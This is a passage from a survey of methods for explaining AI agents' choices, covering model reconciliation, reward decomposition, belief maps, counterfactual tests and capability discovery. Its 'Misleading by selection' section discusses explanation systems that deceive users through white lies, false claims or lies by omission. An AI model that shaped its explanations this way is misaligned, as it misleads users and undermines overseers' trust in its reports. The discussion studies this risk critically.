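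In the main example, a household robot goes to the fridge for a beer, finds none and orders five online. Its owner asks why it ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge. The plan for getting a beer requires that the fridge contains one, and the trace shows that when the robot reached the fridge, it deleted its belief that there was beer inside. The plan also requires that the robot isn't already holding a beer, but this condition was met, so it can't have ruled out the plan.

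The last relevant event isn't always informative. In another test, a self-driving car turns left instead of taking its usual right turn. The event that ruled out the right turn is the deletion of the belief that right was the chosen route, but citing it nearly repeats the question. The useful event is an earlier report of heavy traffic, which Davies and Esfandiari's method can trace back to only if the log links belief changes to the plans that made them.

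Ex-Plan also can't explain a choice between two plans that were both available. That choice depends on how the AgentSpeak software breaks ties, which the log has to record. Davies and Esfandiari tested the method on three small scripted scenarios, so its behaviour on the long, complicated logs of real systems is still unknown.

Winikoff suggests also using reasons to explain agents that don't run on explicit beliefs and goals, by ascribing beliefs and intentions to them based on their behavior. Like a planning model that an engineer writes afterwards, the ascribed beliefs and intentions might not match the agent's own reasons.

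### Correcting the user's model

Reasons help only if the person understands why they matter. "I had a staff card" explains little to someone who doesn't know that the kitchen requires one. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from such gaps. It argues that a plan puzzles people when it is the best plan in the agent's model but not in their own. The explanation should therefore change the user's model just enough to make the plan the best one there too.

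Let M^R be the agent's model and M^H the user's idea of that model. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. A *model reconciliation problem* consists of the two models and a plan π* that is optimal for the agent, meaning that C(π*, M^R) = C*(M^R). The plan is puzzling to the user if C(π*, M^H) > C*(M^H).

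To compare the models, the method breaks each one into small statements, such as "driving requires a tucked arm". Each correction either adds a statement from the agent's model to the user's or removes one that the agent's model doesn't contain. A set of corrections E turns M^H into a new model M̂. The explanation E is *complete* if the plan is optimal in the new model:

C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂).

A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections to the user's beliefs about the agent that makes its plan understandable. However, the user may later learn something else about the agent that makes the plan puzzling again. An explanation is *monotonic* if it stays complete whatever further corrections the user receives, and a *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest such set.

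### Three things to know about the Fetch robot

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the difference with Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. It has to carry a block to another location, and its plan has four actions: pick up the block, tuck in the arm, drive, and put the block down. The user doesn't see why it tucks in its arm, because they don't know three facts:

- **A:** Driving requires a tucked arm.
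- **B:** Driving requires the robot to crouch, which means lowering its torso.
- **C:** Tucking in the arm also makes the robot crouch.

The user does know that the robot has a separate crouch action. If every action costs 1, the combinations of facts give these results:

| Facts the user has learned | Cost of the best plan in the user's model | The robot's plan in the user's model |
|---|---|---|
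| None | 3 | Works, but costs 4 |
| A | 4 | Optimal |
| B | 4 | Does not work |
| C | 3 | Works, but costs 4 |
| A and B | 5 | Does not work |
| A and C | 4 | Optimal |
| B and C | 4 | Optimal |
| A, B and C | 4 | Optimal |

The minimally complete explanation is A alone. If the user then learns B, they will think that the robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch separately, and that its plan therefore can't work. To prevent this, Chakraborti and colleagues give B and C as a minimally monotonic explanation. A and C would do just as well.

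Model restriction would forbid the tuck and correctly report that no plan remains, but the user would still have to work out why. Fact A gives the user the missing rule directly.

A monotonic explanation guarantees only that the user will keep accepting this plan. Someone who has learned only B and C, the larger explanation, will believe that crouching is enough and that the robot can drive with its arm out. If they later control the robot themselves, they may tell it to crouch and drive, which it can't do. Someone who has learned only A will always tuck in the arm first, which works, so in this case the smaller explanation prepares the user better for the next task.

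### Finding the smallest explanation

The software finds a minimally complete explanation by starting from the user's model and adding corrections until the plan becomes optimal, trying smaller sets first. It finds a monotonic explanation by starting from the agent's model and looking for the largest set of misunderstandings the user can safely keep. Both searches can take a long time because checking whether the plan is optimal can mean solving a new planning problem for each candidate model.

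Chakraborti and colleagues tested this with simulated users, which they created by deleting random preconditions and effects from standard planning problems. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences between the agent's model and the user's, the minimally complete explanations had two or three corrections and the minimally monotonic ones had three to five. In logistics problems with only five differences, the minimally complete explanations still needed four or five corrections because nearly all the differences mattered. Search times rose steeply with the number of differences. On one block-stacking problem, going from three to ten increased the time from 18 seconds to almost two hours.

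People seem to explain plans in a similar way. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a study in which participants explained a plan to a teammate whose map might differ from theirs. When the researchers asked them to give as little information as possible, most of the explanations were minimally complete. However, the participants could see both maps, a large advantage that most explainers lack.

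### Guessing what the user believes

Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would have to learn the user's model, M^H, but for their method they assume that it is available and written in the same planning language as the agent's own model.

In the Fetch example, suppose the robot's software wrongly assumes that the user already knows fact C. Adding either A or B would then seem to complete the explanation, so the software may choose B. But a user who knows only B will conclude that the robot's plan doesn't work, and will be more confused than before.

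One reply is that agents can estimate the user's model. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) suggests basing the estimate on past interactions. Another reply is that agents can plan for uncertainty. Krarup and colleagues point to work by Sreedharan in 2018 on finding one explanation that suits a set of possible user models. If the Fetch user may or may not know C, the software can choose A, which works in both cases. The more the possible users differ, the more such an explanation may have to include.

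The user's question also provides evidence about what they misunderstand. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a version in which the user names the plans they expected, and the corrections only have to make the agent's plan at least as good as those. This can shorten the explanation and focus it on what surprised the user, but computing it still requires an estimate of the user's model.

Sometimes the agent's model is wrong and the user can correct it. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a system that helps a commander plan how to fight fires. Its plan includes alerting the fire chief several times, and the commander asks why. RADAR replies that alerting the chief is a precondition for sending rescuers and for sending large fire engines. The commander accepts the first precondition but rejects the second, so RADAR changes its model and makes a new plan.

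### Users who reason or speak differently

An agent can have an accurate model of what the user believes and still not know what the user can work out from those beliefs. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that people can find the optimal plan in any model they hold. That is plausible for four actions with a block, but much less so for the two-robot warehouse, where someone could know every rule and still not see why Tom drives past a pallet. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest simplifying the problem or showing the user an example of a worse plan. They add that researchers are still far from modeling the limits of human reasoning accurately.

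The number of corrections is also a crude measure of how easy an explanation is to understand. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory. The search can weight each correction differently, but someone has to determine the weights.

More fundamentally, the user may have no words for the differences. The method assumes that both models use the same terms, but an agent that learned from images may represent its situation as arrays of numbers. In a 2022 paper, Sreedharan and co-authors addressed this problem with software that learns a simplified model of the agent's task in concepts the user understands. Sreedharan and colleagues also cover the approach in their book. One of the test cases is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The software uses sampled trials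 to identify a relevant precondition or cost, estimates a confidence level for the explanation, and looks for new concepts if the existing ones aren't enough.

This makes an explanation possible where there was none, but the explanation describes a simplified model that the agent never used to choose its actions. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that one could therefore call such reconstructions a form of lie. That label is fair if the software presents them as the agent's own reasoning, but it seems too harsh if the software presents them as facts about the task, such as "jumping here would kill the character".

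### Misleading by selection

Software that can predict how a statement will change someone's beliefs can also change those beliefs with false statements. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the agent's model, and point out that without this rule the same search for explanations could produce deceptive ones. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to make its user eat healthily.

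Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about misleading a teammate in an imaginary rescue team. In one scenario, rubble in several places forces a rescuer to take a roundabout route through a damaged building. A truthful explanation has to mention every pile of rubble, but the rescuer could satisfy their teammate by falsely claiming that a single door is blocked. Across all the scenarios, opinions about misleading a teammate split into two camps.

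The participants were much more tolerant of an explanation that was true but played no part in the rescuer's decision. The explanation was that the two halves of the building weren't connected on the upper map. When the rescuer and the teammate were both human, only 15% objected, and support was even stronger when a robot gave the explanation. People may therefore accept an unfaithful answer as long as its content is accurate, which would give designers little incentive to avoid such answers.

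Even if every explanation must be true, the software can still mislead users by choosing which facts to mention. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that minimal explanations could count as lies by omission, since they may rely on false beliefs the user still holds. The penalties assigned to corrections are meant to favour facts that users find easy to understand, but a company could use them to keep out embarrassing facts. The user would then accept the plan on the basis of true statements, without learning about the robot's faults.

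Chakraborti and colleagues defend leaving facts out by comparing it to how doctors give patients less detail than they give other doctors. But a good doctor leaves out details the patient doesn't need, while a minimal explanation leaves out whatever isn't necessary to make one plan look optimal. The Fetch user who believes that crouching is enough may need the fact that was left out.

A system could reduce this risk by showing the remaining differences on request. It could also use the user's corrected model to plan other likely tasks, check whether those plans would work in its own model, and tell the user any missing fact that would make a plan fail. For Fetch, this check would catch the missing fact about the arm. The check would still depend on a good estimate of what the user believes, and on a designer who wants the user to know such facts.

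## Explaining learned policies by their expected outcomes

An answer can cite an agent's plans, goals and beliefs only if the agent's software stores them, and an agent that learned by trial and error usually stores none. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions and receives a number, the *reward*, after each one. Many such agents learn an *action value* Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and then keeps to its policy of taking the action with the highest value. The values fit in a table for small problems, but for larger ones a neural network computes them from its weights, which are even harder to read than a table.

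Suppose an agent learned to play Link this way, with a reward of 20 for winning and −1 for each keystroke. At the start of the corridor, its value for A, which turns Link towards the key, is 20 − 10 = 10. Its value for D, which moves him towards Ganon, is 8. "Because 10 is more than 8" is a faithful answer to why it pressed A, but a user would learn little from it because it leaves out the key and Ganon. The value for D is 8 because the best way to continue after D is to turn straight back for the key, which takes 12 keystrokes in all. A user could easily think the 8 was the value of fighting Ganon first, but that takes 14 keystrokes and would have a value of 6.

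Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that an answer should describe what the agent expected its action to lead to. They object that earlier methods, borrowed from research on classifiers, only highlight the features of the current situation that prompted the action. An expectation here is just a prediction the agent learned in training, stored in its learned values or alongside them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 works that explain actions by expected states and 10 that use expected rewards.

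### Conditions from a log of states

An older approach summarises when an agent takes a given action, without using expected outcomes. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, record the states a robot passes through and what it does in each. To answer "when do you do X?", their software looks for a short logical condition that separates the states where the robot did X from the others. To answer "why didn't you do X?", it compares the current state with that condition. Because the software needs only this record, it works for hand-written rules as well as for learned tables and neural networks.

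For Link, the answer to "when do you press E?" might be "when Link is next to the key, Ganon or the door". If a user asks why the agent didn't press E in cell 3, the answer is that none of these was next to Link. The user vocabulary has no word for the direction Link faces, so this condition will be wrong in levels where he has to turn first.

A log also can't separate conditions that always occur together. If Link has the key every time he reaches Ganon, the log won't show whether the agent would fight without it. Even a correct condition leaves out the purpose of the action. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) argues that people who ask about behaviour usually want to know the agent's goals, not which properties of the state accompanied a single action.

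Boggess and colleagues extended the approach to teams of agents in 2022 and to questions about the timing of events in 2023. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) cites both papers, as well as SySLLM, a 2025 method in which a language model summarises a whole policy from recorded games, so far only in simple grid worlds.

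### Causal models of actions

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, add purposes by modelling how actions lead to rewards. Their agent plays a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine state variables, such as the number of supply depots. The method has four steps:

1. A person draws a graph of which variables affect which others, and through which action.
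2. While the agent trains, the software uses its stored experiences to fit equations for the size of these effects.
3. To answer "why A?", the software follows the graph from the variable that A changes to the variables that earn reward. It reports the two ends of this chain and leaves out the middle.
4. To answer "why not B?", it simulates the chain for B as well and reports where the two differ.

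In the paper's example, the agent builds a supply depot and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. The software generates the explanation that a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The software bases this on a comparison of the one depot the agent has with the three that are optimal according to the model.

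Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people, who then predicted the agent's next action in new clips. Those who received causal explanations scored 10.9 out of 16 on average, compared with 8.5 for those who only watched the game. Trust in the agent didn't differ reliably between the two groups.

People therefore learned something from the explanations, but it may have been more about StarCraft than about the agent, because the graph would produce the same chain for an agent that built the depot at random. Madumal and colleagues did test whether their equations could predict the agent's actions. The predictions were correct 94.7% of the time in StarCraft but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated walking robot. Even the higher figure is indirect evidence, because the prediction rule assumes that the agent takes whichever action has the largest effect.

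*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) continued this line of work. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) also builds on these models, and treats each one as a collection of causal models, one for every action.

### Splitting the reward

If an agent chooses by comparing values, the values themselves are the best place to look for its reasons. Rewards often have several parts that designers add together before the agent sees them. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts separate. For each type of reward c, the agent learns its own value Q_c(s, a), and the overall value is their sum:

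Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

To explain why the agent preferred action a₁ to a₂, the software subtracts the values type by type:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

One of their test problems is landing a spacecraft by firing its engines. The numbers in this table are invented, but the types of reward come from that problem.

| Type of reward | Fire main engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
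| Penalty for crashing | −8 | −20 | +12 |
| Bonus for landing safely | 85 | 76 | +9 |
| Penalty for speed | −5 | −9 | +4 |
| Main-engine fuel | −18 | −5 | −13 |
| Side-engine fuel | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| **Total** | **48** | **38** | **+10** |

The full list becomes long when there are many types of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 15. The lower risk of crashing contributes only 12, but adding the landing bonus brings the total to 21, so the answer can leave out speed.

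The explanation also shows why both advantages are needed. The larger one is 12, so the software finds the fewest disadvantages that add up to more than 12. Here that is the main-engine fuel alone, at 13. The agent can therefore answer that firing the engine makes a crash less likely and a safe landing more likely, and that these benefits together outweigh the extra fuel.

The separate values are accurate only if the agent learns them correctly. An earlier algorithm called HRA updates the value for each reward type as if the agent would afterwards pursue that reward alone. In a small grid world with gold and treasure, the HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its separate values showed that it expected to collect the gold later and then the treasure too, whereas taking the treasure would have ended the game. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update the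 value for every type assuming the agent will take the action with the highest overall value. They proved that the values then converge to the correct ones when the agent stores them in a table.

They regard HRA's values as misleading because the values don't match what its policy will earn. But the HRA agent chose its actions by adding up these values, so it did walk into the wall because of gold it would never collect. An explanation that cites the mistaken prediction is still faithful, as is one that cites a wrong driving time in a planner's model.

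### Learning the expected states

A drop in the crash penalty does not explain how the spacecraft will avoid crashing. Yau and colleagues want the answer to include the states the agent expects to pass through, and they argue that nobody can recover those states from the values afterwards.

The proof uses a small example. From the first state, an agent can go up or down, and either way it can then earn a reward of 2. The value of the first state is 2 whichever route the agent plans to take, so one can't infer the route from the value. The 8 in the corridor is ambiguous in the same way, since a different journey of the same length would produce the same number.

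Yau and colleagues conclude that no method can produce such explanations after training, but their example supports only the narrower claim that the values alone aren't enough. Someone with a simulator could run the trained policy and see what happens, as van der Waa and colleagues proposed in 2018. Yau and colleagues reply that this shows what the agent will do, which may differ from what it learned to expect. The two may differ, for example, if the environment has changed since training or the agent learned from unrepresentative experience.

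Their solution is to learn a *belief map* H(s, a) together with the values. It records how often the agent expects to reach each state and take each action there, if it starts by taking a in s. After every step in training, the software makes two matching updates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1_{s,a} + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action with the highest value there. The number α sets the size of each update, and γ sets how much later events count. The term 1_{s,a} adds one visit to the current state and action. If both tables start at zero and the reward for each state and action never changes, multiplying each expected number of visits by its reward and adding the results gives exactly Q(s, a). For Link, the map for D would show him going back to the key before he fights Ganon, which a reader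 couldn't tell from the 8 alone.

The method can expose an agent's mistaken expectations. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of experiences, and it stopped taking cards too early. When its cards totaled 7, its belief map showed a higher chance of eventually going bust than a well-trained agent's map did. In another test, a taxi agent had two actions with almost the same value, and the maps showed two equally good routes.

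H matches Q exactly only when both are stored as tables. With neural networks, Yau and colleagues found the maps informative but could not guarantee their accuracy, and they warn that the software might attribute the wrong intention to an agent. A map of every state is also readable only when there are few states. Yau and colleagues suggest recording human concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess, but they didn't test this.

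### Expected and intended outcomes

A belief map shows everything the agent expects, including outcomes that had nothing to do with its choice. For example, the agent correctly predicts that firing the engine uses fuel, but it doesn't fire the engine in order to use fuel.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test for telling these apart. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good had it guaranteed the same outcome. In one example, a robot surgeon operates and the patient dies. The robot didn't intend the death, because withholding surgery would be no more attractive if the patient were guaranteed to die that way too.

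Applied to the landing table, the same test shows that avoiding a crash is a reason to fire the engine and using fuel is not. Firing has a value of 48, and doing nothing has a value of 38. If doing nothing carried the same low risk of a crash as firing, its value would rise to 50, making it the better choice. If it instead used as much fuel as firing, its value would fall to 23, and firing would still be better.

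This calculation works because the agent chooses by comparing the totals in the table. Other agents use values less directly. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends reward decomposition to actor-critic methods, in which one part of the system learns values and another chooses the actions. The values shape the policy during training, but the finished policy can act without them. An answer based on the values then describes why training favoured an action, and the policy may still choose that action in situations where the reason no longer applies.

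### Changing one fact and running the controller again

A more direct way to find out whether something influenced a choice is to change it and see if the choice changes. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) does this for robots that run on a *behaviour tree*. Designers usually write these trees by hand, which makes them easier to examine than a learned policy, but the test works on the same principle for both. The ends of the branches check conditions or carry out actions. Above them, a sequence node runs its branches from left to right until one fails, while a fallback node runs them until one succeeds.

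Love and colleagues' software turns the tree into a causal model with variables for whether each node ran, whether it succeeded and what it decided. A designer specifies which facts each node reads or changes and how these facts affect each other. The model keeps a separate copy of a fact for each time it may change, so an answer can refer to an earlier moment.

When a user asks "why A and not B?", the software restores the recorded situation. It changes one earlier variable at a time, runs the robot's own decision code to work out the consequences, and keeps every change that leads to B. If no single change leads to B, it tries changing two variables at once, and so on.

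In the main example, a robot shows a person a sequence of symbols to repeat from memory. After the person makes a mistake, the robot ends the exercise, and a caregiver asks why it didn't show the sequence again. The answer is that the person's frustration was at 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the sequence if frustration had been 0.7 or lower. The caregiver can then ask why frustration was at 0.8, and the software will search further back.

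To test the method, Love and colleagues changed one fact at the start of a simulation and found the first moment when the robot behaved differently. When they asked the software to explain that difference, its answers included the changed fact in all 687 cases from randomly generated trees and all 196 from the memory exercise.

The researchers also gave two language models a description of the memory exercise and its tree, along with the full record of events, and asked them to explain the same differences. They requested one reason in some prompts and several in others.

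| Method | Found the changed fact | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the causal model | 100% | 0.5 s |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters), one reason | 6% | 2.3 s |
| phi4, several reasons | 20% | 4.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters), one reason | 45% | 14.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, several reasons | 53% | 23.8 s |

The comparison favours the search because it returned almost ten explanations on average, and as many as 37, which gave it more chances to include the right fact. When DeepSeek-R1 had to give a single reason, it named a fact from the search's list 59% of the time. Both models were also small enough to run on one computer and had to do everything in a single prompt. Love and colleagues expect the same problems if several models share the work, but they didn't test that. Their results are also weak evidence about how today's much stronger models would perform.

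The search's perfect score shows only that it works when its model is right, because the designers' causal assumptions matched the rules of the simulation. If a designer forgets that one fact affects another, the search can miss the true cause. The method also assumes that neither the robot nor its surroundings behave randomly. A user would still need help choosing among 37 explanations.

Within these limits, the answers show that a fact influenced the robot's decision, because the robot's own code produces a different decision when the fact changes. But the fact is a trigger rather than an expected outcome, so the caregiver learns that frustration ended the exercise but not what ending it was supposed to achieve.

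### A language model that questions a simulator

Gyevnár and colleagues look for both triggers and consequences by letting a language model run experiments before it explains anything. Their system, AXIS, needs a simulator in which the agents' policies can run. The language model receives a description of what happened and the user's question, and can then make four kinds of request:

- **Add** puts another agent into the scene.
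- **Remove** takes one out.
- **What if** makes an agent do something else from a chosen moment.
- **What** asks what an agent was doing at a certain time.

The simulator runs the changed scene and returns the new movements and rewards as text. The model drafts an explanation, then requests another experiment or stops. After at most ten rounds, it writes a final answer using all the information it has received.

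In one driving scene, another car cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down, and vehicle 0 moves to the left lane. Asked why, DeepSeek-R1 used simulations in which the other car either didn't cut in or wasn't there. Vehicle 0 had no need to avoid it in either case, so the model named the other car as the cause. DeepSeek-V3 also reported that vehicle 0 would have had to slow down significantly if it had stayed in its lane.

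Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on 22 questions about ten driving scenes. Another model, Claude 3.5, compared the explanations with an expert's and scored their correctness from 1 to 5. All five models had higher average scores with AXIS than without a simulator, by 0.23 to 0.64 points.

The evaluator also used each explanation to predict where the car was going and what it would do next. With AXIS, its predictions of the destination improved for four of the five models, while its predictions of the next action improved for two and got worse for three. With DeepSeek-V3, the evaluator predicted the next action correctly 45% of the time using AXIS's explanations, 59% using the ones written without a simulator, and 53% with no explanation.

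With so few questions, a difference of 14 percentage points is only three answers. The AXIS scores are also for the best draft of each explanation, which the researchers picked using the evaluator's own ratings, and a real user would not have those ratings. No people took part, and Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, details that people might not want.

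The two experiments in the lane-change example support different conclusions. Removing the other car and rerunning vehicle 0's policy shows that the car influenced the choice. Forcing vehicle 0 to stay in its lane shows that it would have lost speed, but not that it changed lanes for that reason.

That further step is reasonable for the cars in this study because they used planning algorithms that compare possible routes. A learned policy, however, might simply change lanes whenever a car cuts in. The lost speed may have mattered only during training, when it made changing lanes more rewarding, and rerunning the finished policy would not reveal that. Testing this would require retraining the policy in a simulator where staying behind the other car causes no delay, and checking whether it still learns to change lanes.

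## Describing what an agent can do in the user's own words

All the methods so far start from a question the user has already thought of. Siddharth Srivastava, Pulkit Verma and their colleagues at Arizona State University argue that newcomers often can't think of the right question. Verma and colleagues cite evidence that most non-experts hesitate to ask questions about new AI tools, and add that people often don't know which questions would show the limits of safe use.

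A list of the agent's primitive actions wouldn't help much, because the searching agent and the rule-following agent play Link with the same keys but differ in what they can do. The group therefore proposes that software should test the agent and describe its capabilities to the user before anyone has to ask.

The software needs a simulator in which the agent can act, but it doesn't need to read the agent's code. Verma and colleagues see this as a practical advantage. Many developers already test their agents in simulators, and a company could let customers or regulators assess an agent without revealing how it works.

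### Testing known actions

The group's first version describes actions the user can already name. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) call the method agent interrogation. They imagine a customer deciding whether to let a robot fetch groceries. The customer could ask a human courier whether they would pick up orders from several people, or carry refrigerated food in an ordinary bag. If the courier said yes to both in summer, the customer would have reason to worry. Many robots can't answer such questions because they have no description of their own actions, so the software runs tests in a simulator instead.

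Each test consists of a starting state and a sequence of actions. The result is the number of steps the agent completed and the state it ended up in. The software also needs the user's vocabulary, with a computer-checkable definition of each property, but the agent doesn't have to know it.

From the results, the software works out what role each property plays in each action. A property can be a positive precondition, which must be true beforehand, a negative precondition, which must be false, or not a precondition. Likewise, it can be a positive effect, a negative effect, or not an effect. Two of the nine combinations are redundant, since an action that requires a property to be true doesn't need to make it true, and likewise for false. This leaves seven combinations for each property in each action. With only two actions and five properties, there are 7^(2×5) possible descriptions, or more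 than 280 million.

There are too many candidate descriptions to check one by one, so the software looks for *distinguishing* tests, for which two candidates predict different results. The paper's example is an action that loads a package into a truck. Suppose that in both candidates, the action requires the truck and the package to be in the same place and puts the package in the truck. The only difference is that in the second, the action also removes the package from its old location.

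The software starts with the truck and the package at the depot and has the agent try to load the package twice in a row. Both attempts should work if the first candidate is right, because the package still counts as being at the depot, but the repeat should fail if the second candidate is right. The agent loads the package only once, which is evidence against the first candidate.

To find such a test, the software combines the two candidates into a single planning problem whose goal is to reach a point where they differ, either because only one allows the next action or because they lead to different states. An ordinary planner can then search for the test. Verma and colleagues prove that the planning problem has a solution exactly when a distinguishing test exists.

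The software saves most of the work by starting with an empty description and adding one detail at a time, such as whether loading requires the package to be present. Each detail has three versions. Rejecting one version also rules out every fuller description that contains it: three with one more detail, nine with two more, and so on.

If the agent fails to complete a test while a description is still incomplete, the cause may be a precondition that the software hasn't checked yet. The software then looks for a similar state where the failed action works, and changes one property at a time to find out what the action needs.

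If the vocabulary can express the agent's true model, the procedure always ends with descriptions that predict the same behaviour as that model. In ten standard planning domains, the average number of tests ranged from 17 for the smallest domain to 535 for one based on the card game FreeCell. The software also found the correct descriptions for two simulated environments that reported their states only as images, after the researchers wrote programs to recognise each property in an image.

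Choosing the tests matters. The researchers compared their software with FAMA, a program that learns from recorded behaviour. FAMA's accuracy kept rising and falling as it received more random recordings, because it added conditions that happened to fit the recordings but weren't part of the actions.

### From keystrokes to capabilities

Applied to Link, agent interrogation would describe the keys. The algorithm that Verma and colleagues published in 2022 has to find the capabilities first. Four steps produce a rough list:

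1. The software gives the agent random tasks, each with a start and a goal, and records the states that the agent passes through.
2. It translates every state into the user vocabulary and merges consecutive states that look the same. In the corridor game, the first and fourth keystrokes only turn Link, which the vocabulary can't express, so the ten keystrokes produce eight visible changes.
3. It treats each change as a candidate capability, whose effects are the properties that became true or false. The eighth keystroke, for example, makes "Ganon is alive" false and "cell 6 is empty" true.
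4. It replaces the names of particular objects with placeholders and combines the candidates that then match. "Link in cell 5 defeats Ganon in cell 6" becomes a capability for a player in one cell and a monster in another.

Many changes, such as a step from cell 3 to cell 4, won't interest a user, so the software also accepts a list of the properties the user cares about.

Each candidate so far rests on a few observations. Its preconditions are mostly unsettled, and an effect may have gone unnoticed because it was already true before the change. Three more steps complete the descriptions:

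5. For each capability and property, the software compares the positive, negative and absent versions, first as a precondition and then as an effect. It uses agent interrogation to design a test that separates two versions.
6. The test is a sequence of capabilities, but the agent has no command for "defeat Ganon". The software therefore works out which states the sequence should pass through and fills in each one as a complete game state. These states are the *waypoints*.
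7. The agent tries to get from each waypoint to the next in its own way, and the software discards any version that the result contradicts.

### Does Link need the key to fight?

Verma and colleagues illustrate the last three steps with the property "Ganon is alive". One version of the capability requires Ganon to be alive, and another requires him to be already defeated. The first waypoint is a game in which Ganon is alive and next to Link. The second is the same game without Ganon. The agent gets from the first to the second, so the software discards the version that requires Ganon to be already defeated.

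A log of the corridor game can't show whether Link would fight Ganon without the key. The software can test this by placing Link beside Ganon while the key is still in cell 1. The next waypoint is the same state except that Ganon is gone.

The searching agent would reach a state in which Ganon is gone and the key is still in cell 1 by facing Ganon and pressing E, so its description of "defeat Ganon" wouldn't include the key as a precondition. The rule-following agent always goes for the key first when Link doesn't have it, so it would never reach that state, and its description would include "Link has the key". A user who reads that condition can foresee trouble in the level where Ganon stands between Link and the key.

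### What the theorems guarantee

Verma and colleagues prove four results about the finished description:

- It is *consistent* with the traces, meaning that some capability in the description accounts for every change the software recorded.
- It is *maximally consistent*. If anyone added a further precondition or effect, the description would contradict something that an agent with the same recorded behaviour could do.
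- It is *realizable*. Let f translate complete states into the user vocabulary. A capability c is realizable if, for every state s in which its preconditions hold, there are primitive actions a₁, …, aₙ that lead from s to a state s′ with f(s′) = c(f(s)).
- Discovery is complete in the limit. If every capability has some chance of appearing in a random trace, the probability of finding all of them approaches 1 as the number of traces grows.

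The third result requires only that suitable primitive actions exist, not that the agent would choose them. For example, if an agent freezes whenever Link faces a wall, "defeat Ganon" still counts as realizable because some keystrokes would turn Link towards Ganon, even though this agent would never press those keys.

The fourth result does not establish how many traces are enough. Its proof relies only on the fact that a finite vocabulary and a finite set of objects allow finitely many visible changes, each of which will eventually appear. If a capability never appears in the traces, it is missing from the description, and the user gets no indication of the gap.

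### How the assumptions can fail

The algorithm assumes *determinism*, meaning that chance plays no part in what an action does. A robot that drops one cup in five violates this assumption. The software will infer that the robot can never pick up cups or that it always can, depending on whether it drops the cup during a test.

*Full observability* means the agent can see the complete state. If Link could see only the cells around him, whether he found the key would depend on where he had already looked, and no one could predict it from a list of facts about the game.

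The capabilities must also be *expressible*, which means the user vocabulary must contain every property that affects the result, and a plain list of conditions must be enough. If an agent could open the door either with the key or by pushing a block onto a switch, neither would be necessary, and the software could not write "the key or the block". The definitions can also cause problems. In one of the paper's examples, block a is on block b if it is higher and directly above, so the top block of a tower is on every block below it.

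*Local connectivity* requires that the agent's primitive actions can lead between any two complete states that look identical in the user vocabulary. This holds for the direction Link faces, since he can always turn. It could fail in Escape, a game in which the player clears a path by pushing blocks into holes, if the vocabulary didn't cover the blocks and holes, as it actually does. A blocked path and a cleared path could then look the same to the user, but the agent couldn't return to the blocked path because no move takes a block back out of a hole.

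Expressibility matters most because it makes a finite number of tests sufficient. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (2026) proves that black-box tests can't, in general, certify that a rule-like capability holds everywhere. This is true even if the tester knows the agent is as simple as a Boolean circuit of limited size, because a small circuit can follow a rule on every tested input and break it on another.

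The algorithm avoids this problem by assuming that states with the same relevant properties give the same results, so a test in one level also counts for others. No number of tests can prove this assumption, but a single test can disprove it, for example if the agent fails in one state after succeeding in another that looks the same to the user.

### Tests in four games

Verma and colleagues tried the algorithm in the games Zelda, Escape, Cook-Me-Pasta and Snowman. In Cook-Me-Pasta, the player combines ingredients in the right order and may have to unlock a room to get them. In Snowman, the player carries the parts of a snowman to one spot and assembles them from the bottom up. In each game, they used both search agents and policy agents with hand-coded rules.

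Both kinds of agent needed more tests on larger grids. The policy agents almost always needed more tests than the search agents, because they failed to reach the many waypoints that didn't fit their rules. Each of their tests was faster, though, since a policy agent only had to follow its rules while a search agent had to explore the possible states.

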